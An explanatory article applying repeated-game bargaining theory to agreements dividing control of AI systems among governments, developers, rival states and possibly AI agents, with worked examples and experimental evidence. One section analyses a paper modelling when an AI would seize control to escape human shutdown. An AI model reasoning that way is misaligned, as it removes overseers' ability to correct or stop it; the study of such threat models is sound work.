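# Will a compromise over control of an AI system hold? Repeated bargaining, discounting and uncertain growth

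## What a compromise over control is, and how it can hold without an enforcer

A compromise over control is an agreement that divides authority over an AI system's training, release, use and shutdown, or the benefits of that authority, among parties who would each prefer a larger share. Governments make such agreements with AI developers, developers make them with their investors, and researchers have drafted them for rival states. Courts can enforce some of these agreements, but for the many that no court enforces, survival depends on what each party stands to gain by staying in. Game theorists have studied such agreements for decades, mostly in trade and arms control, and their tools apply to AI with some adjustment.

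### What the parties divide

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. Someone must also be accountable for failing to use that capacity. They observe that companies currently build and decide, outside evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Because building, checking and stopping are divided this way, a party can give up one of these powers and keep the others, which is what makes a compromise possible.

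The parties can bargain over which models to train, when to release them, which uses to permit and when to shut a system down. They can also bargain over access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), access to computing power, and income. Income can be split in any proportion, but the power to shut a system down is harder to divide, although two parties can agree that either may use it alone or that both must consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning that someone can in fact stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that someone has the authority, information and time to decide to stop it. An overseer (a party, usually a government or board, entitled to limit what a developer does) gains little by bargaining for authority over a system that nobody can technically stop.

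### Four kinds of bargain

A developer and a government usually bargain over the use and release of an AI system. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The two sides did not settle. President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which the administration reportedly completed in August and declined to publish, concerns release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only.

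Rival developers and rival states bargain mainly over speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime for states that bars anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Hardware mechanisms monitor what the chips are doing, new chips go only to monitored data centres, and the states restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Each state gives up some authority over its own training runs and can verify everyone else's in return.

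Other parties co-own a single system, or come close enough that the same analysis applies. Microsoft is the largest shareholder in OpenAI. Under terms announced in April 2026, Microsoft keeps its $135 billion stake and, until 2030, a capped share of OpenAI's revenue, but gives up its exclusive right to host the models, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports. Its licence to the models is now non-exclusive and runs through 2032, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies also dropped a clause that could have cut Microsoft off once OpenAI built a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

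Humans may also bargain with an AI agent itself. An agent might accept monitoring and shutdown in return for humans giving some weight to its goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that humans and AI systems can miss out on mutual gains when they struggle to make credible commitments or to build trust or a reputation. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI systems may be able to modify themselves, create successors and model one another, and expects these abilities to change which promises are believable.

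### Where the enforcer is missing

*Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* points out that almost all contracts rely on a mixture of enforcement by courts and other third parties and enforcement by the parties themselves. The mixture varies a good deal across the bargains above. OpenAI and Microsoft can sue each other. Anthropic sued the government after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. A California court struck down one designation in August 2026, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another at the end of September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) remarks that the government only had to win once. No court can enforce a bargain between rival states, or between a human and an AI agent.

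*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one that stays in force only as long as each party believes it does better by continuing than by ending it. With no enforcer, the parties judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the terms, and a party that discovers a violation can only respond by ending the agreement. The agreement therefore holds only if no party can gain more from a violation than it would lose in future benefits.

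### A running example

Suppose that two parties, A and B, share control of an AI system that yields 100 a year. (The figures in this example and its variations are invented for illustration.) Under their agreement A receives x a year and B receives 100 − x. Either party can break the agreement and seize the whole 100 for one year. The other then stops cooperating, and from the following year each side gets 30 a year, since the two now spend much of their effort duplicating and obstructing each other's work. The payoffs in any single year are these:

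| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets x, B gets 100 − x | A gets 0, B gets 100 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 100, B gets 0 | each gets 30 |

The 30 is each party's fallback, which is what it gets if the agreement fails. This may differ from what it had before AI. Bargaining theorists call the fallback the disagreement point. The 100 is the temptation, which is what a party gets by breaking the agreement while the other still keeps it.

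If A and B met for only one year, both would break the agreement. Breaking it yields 100 rather than x if the other side keeps it, and 30 rather than 0 if the other side breaks it. Clifton calls the first motive "greed", which is the temptation minus the share, and the second "fear", which is the fallback minus what a party gets when it alone keeps the agreement. With an equal split, greed is 50 and fear is 30, so both favor breaking the agreement.

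This changes in a repeated game, where the same parties face the same choice period after period, with no known last period. B can now keep the agreement as long as A has always kept it, and never cooperate again after one breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is believable because, once B expects A to go on breaking the agreement, B gets 30 by refusing to cooperate and 0 by cooperating. No threat in this game is harsher, because A can always secure 30 a year by refusing to cooperate, whatever B does.

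How much the threat influences A depends on A's discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. A low δ may reflect impatience or doubt that the relationship will last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the second interpretation. In its race game, play stops with a probability of 0.2 after the fifth round and every later one, so δ is 0.8 even for a perfectly patient player.

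Now for the derivation. Let V be the value to A of keeping the agreement forever. A gets x this year and then faces the same situation again next year, weighted by δ:

V = x + δV, so V = x / (1 − δ).

If A breaks the agreement, it gets 100 this year and 30 in every later year. The stream of 30s is worth 30 / (1 − δ) at the moment it starts, and it starts a year from now, so breaking is worth

100 + 30δ / (1 − δ).

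A keeps the agreement if the first value is at least as large as the second:

x / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 30δ / (1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ:

x ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 30δ.

Collect the terms in δ:

**x ≥ 100 − 70δ.**

Each year is the same, so a party that gains nothing by breaking the agreement now also gains nothing by planning to break it later. The same condition applies to B's share, 100 − x ≥ 100 − 70δ, which rearranges to x ≤ 70δ. Both parties' conditions must be met for the agreement to hold.

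An equal split holds if 50 ≥ 100 − 70δ, so δ must be at least 50/70, or about 0.714. A side that breaks the split gains an extra 50 this year but loses 20 in every later year. At δ = 0.8 those losses are worth 80 today, more than the gain of 50, so the agreement holds, but at δ = 0.7 they are worth only about 47, so it fails.

At δ = 0.8, any split from 44–56 to 56–44 holds. A 60–40 split does not, because the party with 40 gains 60 at once by breaking the agreement and gives up only 10 a year, which is worth 40 today. That split needs a δ of at least 0.857. Below 0.714, no split of the 100 holds.

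Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form for two states. Each state can cheat for a time Δ before the other detects it and responds, and each discounts the future at a continuous rate r. Replacing δ with e^(−rΔ) makes the two conditions match. The "year" in the running example is therefore the time a breach goes unanswered, and faster detection has the same effect as more patience. Fearon also finds that an equal split is the easiest to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse share of an unequal deal has more reason to renege.

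Meeting the threshold shows only that the agreement can hold. If each party expects the other to break it every year, each will break it, however patient they are. The model also fixes the total at 100 whoever is in charge, but control of AI doesn't have to work that way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that several parties can lose control at the same time.

A shared danger can help an agreement hold. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Two possible patterns are racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding development to the speed of safety work). Each is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by departing from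 it alone. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are when the risk is in between.

If a seizure in the running example carries a one-in-five chance of a disaster at the end of the year, after which nobody gets anything, the expected fallback drops from 30 to 24. The condition becomes x ≥ 100 − 76δ, so an equal split needs a δ of only 0.658.

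### Which split the parties choose

At δ = 0.8 there are many workable splits, and A and B disagree about which is best. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution. Write u for what a party gets from the agreement and d for its fallback. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. Nash derived it from a few conditions: no other agreement should leave both parties better off, parties in symmetrical positions should get the same, and striking out options that the parties would not have chosen should change nothing. Rescaling either party's utility makes no difference either. In the running example the product is (x − 30)(70 − x), which is largest at x = 50. More generally, when the parties can divide money freely, each ends up with its fallback plus half of the surplus.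 A better fallback therefore buys better terms.

The Nash solution does not establish that either party will honour the agreement. Nash assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, but a party that seizes control does so. Suppose A's fallback is 50, B's is 10 and δ is 0.75. The surplus over the fallbacks is 40, so the Nash solution is 70–30. Under the same derivation with these fallbacks, A needs at least 62.5 to keep the agreement and B needs at least 32.5. B would therefore break the 70–30 deal in the first year. A 65–35 deal would hold, so A does better by asking for 65 than for the 70 its bargaining position seems to justify.

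### Three separate questions

Reaching a deal, making it last, and making it good for the weaker side are different goals, and achieving one may make another harder to achieve.

Patience helps a deal last, but Fearon shows that it can also delay the deal, because a party that cares about the distant future has more to gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose that A and B can choose only between 55–45 and 45–55, and that each gets only its fallback of 30 while it waits for the other to concede. Both splits hold at a discount factor of δ = 0.8 and are far more secure at δ = 0.95. In the equilibria of Fearon's model that involve delay, the expected wait is about a year and a half at δ = 0.8 and about six and a half years at δ = 0.95. Fearon also infers that parties who expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the serious negotiations we observe will tend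 to be those where enforcement looked manageable.

Clifton, drawing on the literature on war, lists other reasons talks can fail: private information that each side has an incentive to misrepresent, stakes that the parties cannot divide, and the inability to commit to a settlement. Indivisible stakes seem a serious obstacle when the parties are bargaining over something like sole authority over shutdown. Clifton describes a way around this for two countries disputing a territory. If they agree on each side's chances of winning a war, they can award the territory by a lottery with those odds and avoid the damage of a war. But without an enforcer, the loser may not accept the result, so the parties still need a way to make the deal last.

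A deal can last because the weaker side has no good alternative. In the example with unequal fallbacks, B needed 32.5 to stay. If B's fallback drops from 10 to 0, B will stay for 25. More deals now hold, but every added deal is worse for B than any that held before. Fearon likewise argues that the less powerful a state is, the more willing it is to live with terms that disadvantage it. A deal's durability is therefore not evidence that it is fair, even when power isn't shifting steadily toward one side.

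The threshold of 0.714 rests on simplifying assumptions, which the following tests relax in turn. The tests begin with how much each side must value the future, then allow for unpredictable growth. Later tests cover deals in which control passes back and forth, deals in which one side keeps gaining power, and whether a breach would be noticed and answered in time. Bargains with an AI system itself and terms for parties who forecast the future differently need separate treatment. Actual bargains over AI come last because judging them requires all of the tests.

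## Working out how much each side must value the future

The equal split in the running example holds only if each party's discount factor is at least 0.714. Nobody can look up the discount factor of a government or a company, so the practical way to estimate one is to take it apart. (The figures in the examples below are again invented, except where they come from a named paper.)

### What a discount factor consists of

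Some of the discounting comes from impatience. A party that is indifferent between 95 now and 100 in a year has a discount factor of 0.95, and if impatience were the only reason to discount, the equal split would be safe. But a party also discounts future payoffs because it may not be there to collect them. Ministers lose office, safety institutes lose funding and directors lose their seats. Suppose that A has only a 0.7 chance each year of keeping its role until the next. A payoff due in a year then counts for 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of its face value. Breaking the equal split still brings A an extra 50 at once, while the 20 a year that it gives up afterwards is now worth only about 40 in total, so A breaks the agreement even though it is hardly impatient.

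If A would receive the same amount after leaving its role whether it kept or broke the agreement, that amount doesn't affect its choice, because it cancels out of the comparison. If voters would still blame a minister years later for breaking the agreement, that minister has more to lose, and 0.665 is too low.

The estimate also depends on who decides whether to honour the agreement. If a ministry's permanent staff decide, 0.95 may be the better figure, because the ministry may outlast many ministers. The 0.7 figure applies only if the official might leave in any year. An official who will certainly leave on a known date has nothing to protect in the final year, and so will break the agreement then. Both parties can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. A fixed term can therefore do more damage than an insecure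 job, unless the successor takes the agreement over.

The time the other side needs to answer a breach also enters the discount factor, as Fearon's condition showed. If B answers within three months, the factor that matters is the one for a quarter of a year, which is the fourth root of 0.665, or 0.903. All the payoffs shrink to a quarter as well, so the threshold stays at 0.714 and the equal split now holds. By breaking it A gains 12.5 and then loses 5 in every later quarter, a loss worth about 47 today. In fact any answer within just under ten months would do. If A were certain to keep its role, B could take six and a half years. B probably can't make a minister's job any safer, but it may be able to check on compliance more often. (How quickly anyone could detect a breach of an AI agreement is a question for later, as is the effect of growth on the discount factor.)

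Responding quickly to a breach helps only if the gain from the breach builds up over time. Someone who copies a model's weights may have them within hours, and a response the following week does not undo the copying.

### When patience breaks the agreement

The breaches discussed so far are reversible, so the other side can respond to them later. An irreversible breach settles control permanently, and when one is possible, patience makes the agreement harder to sustain.

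Suppose that A gets 50 a year under the equal split but could try to seize the system permanently. The attempt costs 50, once, and has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, A gets 100 a year for ever, starting now. If it fails, A gets nothing from then on. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 / (1 − δ), and the attempt is worth 60 / (1 − δ) − 50. A therefore makes the attempt if

10 / (1 − δ) > 50, which means **δ > 0.8.**

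By attacking, A would lose 50 once and gain an expected extra 10 a year. At δ = 0.7 the yearly gains are worth about 33, so A keeps the agreement. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 100, so A attacks.

If A can also break the agreement in the reversible way, the equal split holds only for discount factors between 0.714 and 0.8. Below that range, A grabs a year's income, and above it, A tries to take everything. Lengthening the parties' horizons, the usual advice for making agreements last, can therefore backfire when one side could seize an AI system permanently.

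A larger share would remove A's temptation to seize control, since at 60 a year A expects to gain nothing from a seizure, however patient it is. But if B has the same option, B needs 60 too, and there is only 100 to divide. Reducing the chance that a seizure succeeds works better. If that chance is 50%, neither party in this example would gain by attacking an equal split, whatever its discount factor.

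Evenly matched sides may still fight, though. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed that parties can choose war even without the misperception, missing information or irrationality that theorists usually use to explain it, because an advantage over an opponent today can lead to a compounding advantage later. By settling, both sides share what is available now but give up the chance of a permanent advantage.

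A small example, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that each side must spend 10 a year guarding its half, so that peace yields 40 a year each. A fight destroys 30 of the first year's 100. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 70 and the full 100 in every later year, with no rival left to guard against. After paying for its guard in the first year, each can expect 25 that year and 50 a year from then on. Fighting beats peace if

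25 + 50δ / (1 − δ) > 40 / (1 − δ), which means δ > 0.6.

Two patient parties would both rather fight, even though neither has an advantage or has misjudged anything. If they could agree to stop arming, peace would be worth 50 a year to each and would be better than fighting at every discount factor. But they would need a way to enforce that agreement.

There is some experimental evidence that, when parties cannot write contracts that cover everything, open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) derived this prediction from theory in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* and confirmed it in a laboratory experiment.

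Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI system would take over rather than let humans keep the power to shut it down. The AI earns a reward r in each period and faces a probability p of permanent shutdown. It can take over instead, which costs it C as well as one period's reward. A takeover always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. Writing γ for the AI's patience, the two options are worth

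- complying: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking over: −C + γr / (1 − γ).

The term γ(1 − p) is patience times the chance of survival, the same product as 0.95 × 0.7 above. When C is zero, setting the two values equal gives (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0, and the root that lies between 0 and 1 is

γ* = (1 − √p) / (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + √p).

At a 1% risk of shutdown, the threshold for γ is about 0.91. Saklakov proves that the advantage of taking over increases steadily with γ, so the AI gains from a takeover exactly when γ is above the threshold. He also proves that the threshold is higher when the AI must give up more reward to take over. An AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown would give up as much as 48.75 periods' reward to take over. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up about 3.7 periods' reward. With γ = 0.5, it would not take over even if it had to give up nothing, although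 its risk of shutdown is 50% in every period.

The threshold falls as the risk of shutdown rises, to 0.76 at a 10% risk and 0.65 at 30%. The effective discount factor alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an AI system would take over. Suppose two systems both have an effective discount factor of 0.665. One is impatient, with γ = 0.665, and faces no risk of shutdown. It has no reason to take over, since it would lose a period's reward and gain nothing. The other has γ = 0.95 and a 30% risk, and it would give up 16 periods' reward to be rid of that risk. The two would behave identically if the only possible breach were reversible. Similarly, a ruler who expects to lose office soon has a low effective discount factor, but the same insecurity is a motive for seizing control if the ruler could use an AI system to stay in power.

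Some of the paper's wider conclusions go beyond what it proves. Saklakov writes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove the off switch, but according to the threshold, this depends on the AI's patience. How actual AI models discount the future is a separate empirical question. The conclusions also depend heavily on the assumption that takeovers never fail. If a failed takeover led to shutdown, the AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk would need a success rate of about 51% for a takeover to be worthwhile, even at no cost.

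There is also a gap in the argument that peace is impossible whenever the AI loses nothing by taking over. Saklakov reasons that humans would foresee the takeover and shut the AI down first. But the calculation of the AI's incentive holds p fixed, even when humans decide to trust it. If trusting the AI meant setting p to zero, the AI would never gain by taking over in this model. So the model allows a bargain, though humans would have to give up some of the control they were bargaining to keep.

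### Patience wins better terms, but perhaps not lasting ones

Discounting affects which deal the parties strike as well as whether it survives. Nash's bargaining solution doesn't model time. But in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each refusal delays the outcome by a round.

Let a be the share that A gets when A proposes, and b the share that B gets when B proposes. B can refuse A's offer and make its own proposal a round later, which is worth δ_B × b to B today. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to accept less. The same holds when B proposes, so

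a = 1 − δ_B b and b = 1 − δ_A a.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Rubinstein's result:

**a = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).**

With δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.6, A gets 0.4 / 0.46, or 87% of the pie, if it makes the first proposal, and 78% if B does. A gets most of the pie in both cases because it is more patient than B.

In the running example, the same two parties could not sustain an 87–13 deal. With a discount factor of 0.6, B needs 100 − 42 = 58 to keep the agreement, and it would not even sign for 13, which is less than its fallback of 30. The formula assumes that the parties get nothing while they bargain. If each gets 30 a year during the talks, they are bargaining only over the surplus of 40, and A ends up with 30 plus 87% of 40, or about 65. B would sign for the remaining 35 but break the agreement in the first year, because 35 is still less than 58.

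Impatience weakens B's bargaining position, but it also means B needs a larger share to keep to the deal afterwards. A needs only 37, so a deal lasts if it gives B anything from 58 to 63. Because A is patient, it ought to concede the 58, since keeping 42 a year for ever is worth 420 to A, whereas 30 a year is worth 300.

A lasting split exists only if δ_A + δ_B is at least 1.43, because A needs 100 − 70δ_A, B needs 100 − 70δ_B, and together these cannot exceed 100. One patient party can therefore make up for an impatient one. The insecure minister with a factor of 0.665 would stay for about 53.5, even if breaches went unanswered for a year, and a partner with a factor of 0.764 or more would accept the rest.

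Real bargainers may not press their advantage as far as the formula implies. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* tested players with unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, influenced the outcome. The model that fitted the data included a bias toward refusing unfair offers. In the example above, such a bias would move the deal toward terms that B might keep.

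### How well the threshold predicts what people do

Economists test these conditions by having people play for money. After every round, a computer randomly determines whether the game continues. The players know the probability of another round, which serves as δ, as in the AI race experiment.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran such an experiment with 266 New York University undergraduates. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated games and changed partners after every one. In each round, a player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, who got 12. If both defected, each got 25. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was either 0.5 or 0.75. The last two columns give the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all games.

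| Reward for mutual cooperation | Threshold for δ | Cooperated at δ = 0.5 | Cooperated at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

The game with a reward of 32 is very close to the running example. It passes the test at δ = 0.75, but only about a quarter of players opened by cooperating. Failing the test was much more informative than passing it. In the one treatment below its threshold, cooperation in opening rounds fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% later.

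Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found the same pattern in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 players and 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors. By their seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was below the threshold, compared with 49% when it was above.

Much of the shortfall comes from doubt about the other player. The threshold of 0.714 assumes that A is sure B will keep the agreement as long as A does. Suppose instead that A thinks B equally likely to play the grim trigger or to break the agreement every year. Keeping the agreement until B breaks it is then worth

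½ × 50 / (1 − δ) + ½ × 30δ / (1 − δ),

and breaking it from the start is worth

½ × [100 + 30δ / (1 − δ)] + ½ × 30 / (1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second only if δ ≥ 0.8. Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it passes this test. At δ = 0.75 A would have to be at least 75% confident in B before cooperating, but at 0.903, the factor when B answers breaches quarterly, 18% is enough. Faster answers thus make an agreement less dependent on trust. (In the example of permanent seizure, 0.8 was also the point above which A would attack. With those figures, an equal split that is robust to distrust is exposed to seizure.)

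Risk dominance predicts behaviour somewhat better than the basic threshold. In the pooled data, 16% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game where cooperation was not risk dominant, and 56% where it was, so 44% still did not cooperate even then. In two of the treatments, the risk-dominance threshold was exactly 0.8, as in the running example, and δ was 0.875. Only 30% and 35% of players cooperated in these, although each had just 20 players. With the payoffs that nearly match the running example and δ at 0.95, 60% of 36 players cooperated. A party should want both sides' discount factors to be comfortably above 0.8 before relying on an agreement like this one.

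Players also respond more to the chance of future rounds as they gain experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts cooperation from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Governments and AI developers have had little practice bargaining over control, so their early behaviour may follow the incentives less closely than an experienced player's would.

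Known end dates seem to reduce cooperation, as the reasoning about fixed terms implies, but the evidence is mixed. Pedro Dal Bó found in 2005 that people cooperated significantly more in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a known end. A later experiment, in which players contributed to a shared fund, found that average contributions were similar in both cases but dropped more sharply toward a known end.

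Most people also don't punish the way the grim trigger requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked players for their strategies in the game resembling the running example. At δ = 0.9, 17% chose the grim trigger and 39% chose tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move and so allows a return to cooperation. At δ = 0.75, nearly half chose to defect every time.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied what 394 students expected of each other over 25 games with the 2011 payoffs and δ = 0.75. Each student picked one of ten strategies and, in the first and last games, estimated how many others would pick each one. In the first game, 187 students gave estimates close to an even spread over all ten, as people with no idea might. After 24 games of practice, 113 still did. By then, one group of 15 typically put the chance that the other player would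 always defect at 98%, while a group of 27 put it at 2%. The reward for cooperation varied between sessions, which may explain part of this spread. But if a deal needs 75% confidence to get going, disagreement on this scale could easily stop it.

People do not play optimally even when they know their opponent's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told 100 students that they were playing a computer that followed the grim trigger, and explained the strategy to them. The payoffs put the threshold at δ = 0.5, so a player who cared only about money should always cooperate above it and always defect below it. Cooperation in opening rounds rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a far stronger response than people show when they play each other. Yet more than half of the students cooperated at δ = 0.4, where defecting would have earned more, and only two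 made the best choice in every round of all 24 games.

About half of the students cooperated at least once after they had set off the computer's permanent punishment, which could only lose them money. Others started by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, even though the chance of another round never changed. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with practice. A party to a real agreement might likewise break it on a hunch that the other side is about to leave, even when the actual odds make staying the better choice.

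Most of these players could not talk to each other, whereas parties to a bargain over AI normally negotiate first. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate critical discount factor for games in which players can communicate before choosing their strategies. Its predictions differ from those of both the basic threshold and risk dominance, and it was useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. Cooperation rates from games without communication are therefore an uncertain guide to negotiated agreements.

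## Allowing for growth that nobody can forecast

The running example pays 100 a year for ever, but few people expect the value of an AI system to stand still. If the sum grows, a party that breaks the agreement gives up large amounts later for a smaller amount now, which should help the agreement last. On the other hand, a party that expects to be rich later may not care much about those amounts. (The figures in the examples are still invented. The growth rates of actual AI come from the named sources.)

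### How growth enters the discount factor

Let β be the discount factor as the previous section estimated it, from impatience and the chance of keeping one's role. Suppose that every payoff in the running example grows by the same proportion, g, each year. (Growth that favours one side changes relative power, which needs a test of its own.) Economists usually describe the value of resources with the function

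u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η),

where c is what a party gets in a year and η, the Greek letter eta, measures how fast extra resources lose value. With η = 0 they never do, as in all the examples so far. With η = 1, where a logarithm replaces the formula, one more unit is worth half as much to a party that has twice as much. With η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

Next year's payoffs are 1 + g times as large as this year's, so their utilities are (1+g)^(1−η) times this year's. Next year's game is therefore a scaled copy of this year's. If growth varies at random, independently from year to year, the value of keeping the agreement is

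V = u(x) + β·E[(1+g)^(1−η)]·V,

where E stands for the average over the possible growth rates, weighted by their probabilities. This is the equation from the running example with a new discount factor:

**δ = β·E[(1+g)^(1−η)].**

When η = 0, the effective discount factor is β times average growth, so growth makes the agreement easier to keep. A party with β = 0.65 falls below the required 0.714 if nothing grows. At 20% growth, its effective discount factor is 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78, and it keeps the agreement.

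A higher η also changes the threshold, because it changes how much a party wants the 100 and how much it dreads the 30. In general a party keeps the agreement if δ is at least

gain / (gain + yearly loss),

which for η = 0 is 50 / (50 + 20). For η = 2, measure utility as −3000/c, which is the same function in more convenient units. Then 100 is worth −30, 50 is worth −60 and 30 is worth −100. Breaking the equal split now gains 30 and loses 40 in every later year, so the threshold drops to 30/70, or 0.43.

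The table gives the effective discount factor of a party with β = 0.8.

| | Threshold | No growth | 20% growth | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| η = 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| η = 2 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If the factor is 1 or more, the later losses add up without limit, so no temptation in the example could outweigh them. With η = 1, growth makes no difference. With η = 2, the agreement holds under 20% growth but not under yearly doubling, because next year's stakes are then twice as large but each unit matters only a quarter as much.

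The low threshold for η = 2 holds only if the parties trust each other completely. A party that keeps the agreement while the other breaks it gets nothing that year, which this utility function treats as infinitely bad, so the slightest doubt would stop it from cooperating. Even if it got 10 instead of nothing, at 20% growth and β = 0.8 it would have to be 80% sure that the other side would keep its word rather than break the agreement every year. With η = 0 and the same growth, less than 5% certainty would be enough.

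### Not knowing the growth rate

Uncertainty about growth does not necessarily make an agreement weaker. Take η = 2 and β = 0.8 again, and suppose that each year brings either no growth or a tripling, with even odds. The average growth factor is 2, as with certain doubling, but the effective discount factor is

0.8 × ½ × (1 + ⅓) = 0.53,

which is above 0.43. The agreement holds, although certain doubling would break it. The years without growth make the difference, since in those years the party still badly wants what the agreement gives it. This works for any η above 1. For η between 0 and 1 uncertainty does slight harm: with η = 0.5, certain doubling multiplies β by 1.41 and the gamble multiplies it by 1.37.

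All this assumes that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. Suppose instead that the growth rate is drawn at random once and never changes, and that after a year the parties learn whether the total stays constant or triples every year. If it stays constant, the effective factor is 0.8 and the agreement holds, but if it triples, the factor is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, and the agreement breaks.

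Neither party has a reason to break the agreement before they learn how fast growth will be. A party that breaks it gains 30 units of utility at once, but if growth turns out slow, it loses 40 a year from then on, which is worth 160 today. Even at a probability of one half, that loss outweighs the gain. Both parties can therefore sign in good faith and keep their word for a year, and the agreement can still collapse when they learn that growth is fast. Compliance during that year would be weak evidence that the agreement could survive fast growth.

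An agreement that fails in the fast world with yearly checks would hold if every breach were answered within seven and a half months. If the other side responds after a fraction t of a year, the relevant factor is 0.27 to the power of t, which stays above the required 0.43 as long as t is less than about 0.64.

### A boom that will pass

A temporary boom is more dangerous to an agreement than lasting growth, at least when η is 0. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied firms that keep prices high by an unspoken understanding and face demand that varies at random. Each firm sees current demand before setting its price. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom captures an unusually large market, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

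Suppose that the AI system in the running example yields 150 or 50 each year, at random, and that the fallback stays at 30% of the total. In a good year a party gains 75 by breaking the equal split. It still loses only 20 a year on average afterwards, so the split needs

δ ≥ 75 / (75 + 20) = 0.79.

A discount factor of 0.56 would be enough in a lean year, but the agreement has to hold in good years too. If the total rose from 100 to 150 and stayed there, the gain from breaking the agreement would also be 75, but the yearly loss afterwards would be 30, so the threshold would be 0.714 as before.

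In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep their agreement in booms by lowering the price, which reduces the gain from cheating. The parties to an agreement over an AI system could similarly leave some capacity idle in booms, in a way that neither could reverse within the year. Suppose that the system yields 90 in most years and 190 in one year out of ten, which averages 100, and that δ is 0.8. In a boom each party could gain 95 by breaking the agreement and would lose only 80 in present value. If they hold the boom year's yield down to 140, the gain and the loss are both 70, so the agreement just holds, but they forgo 50 of output in each boom year. This works only if booms are rare. When good and lean years are equally common, holding back in the good ones reduces the value of the agreement too much, and no cut can make a split hold if it fails the 0.79 test.

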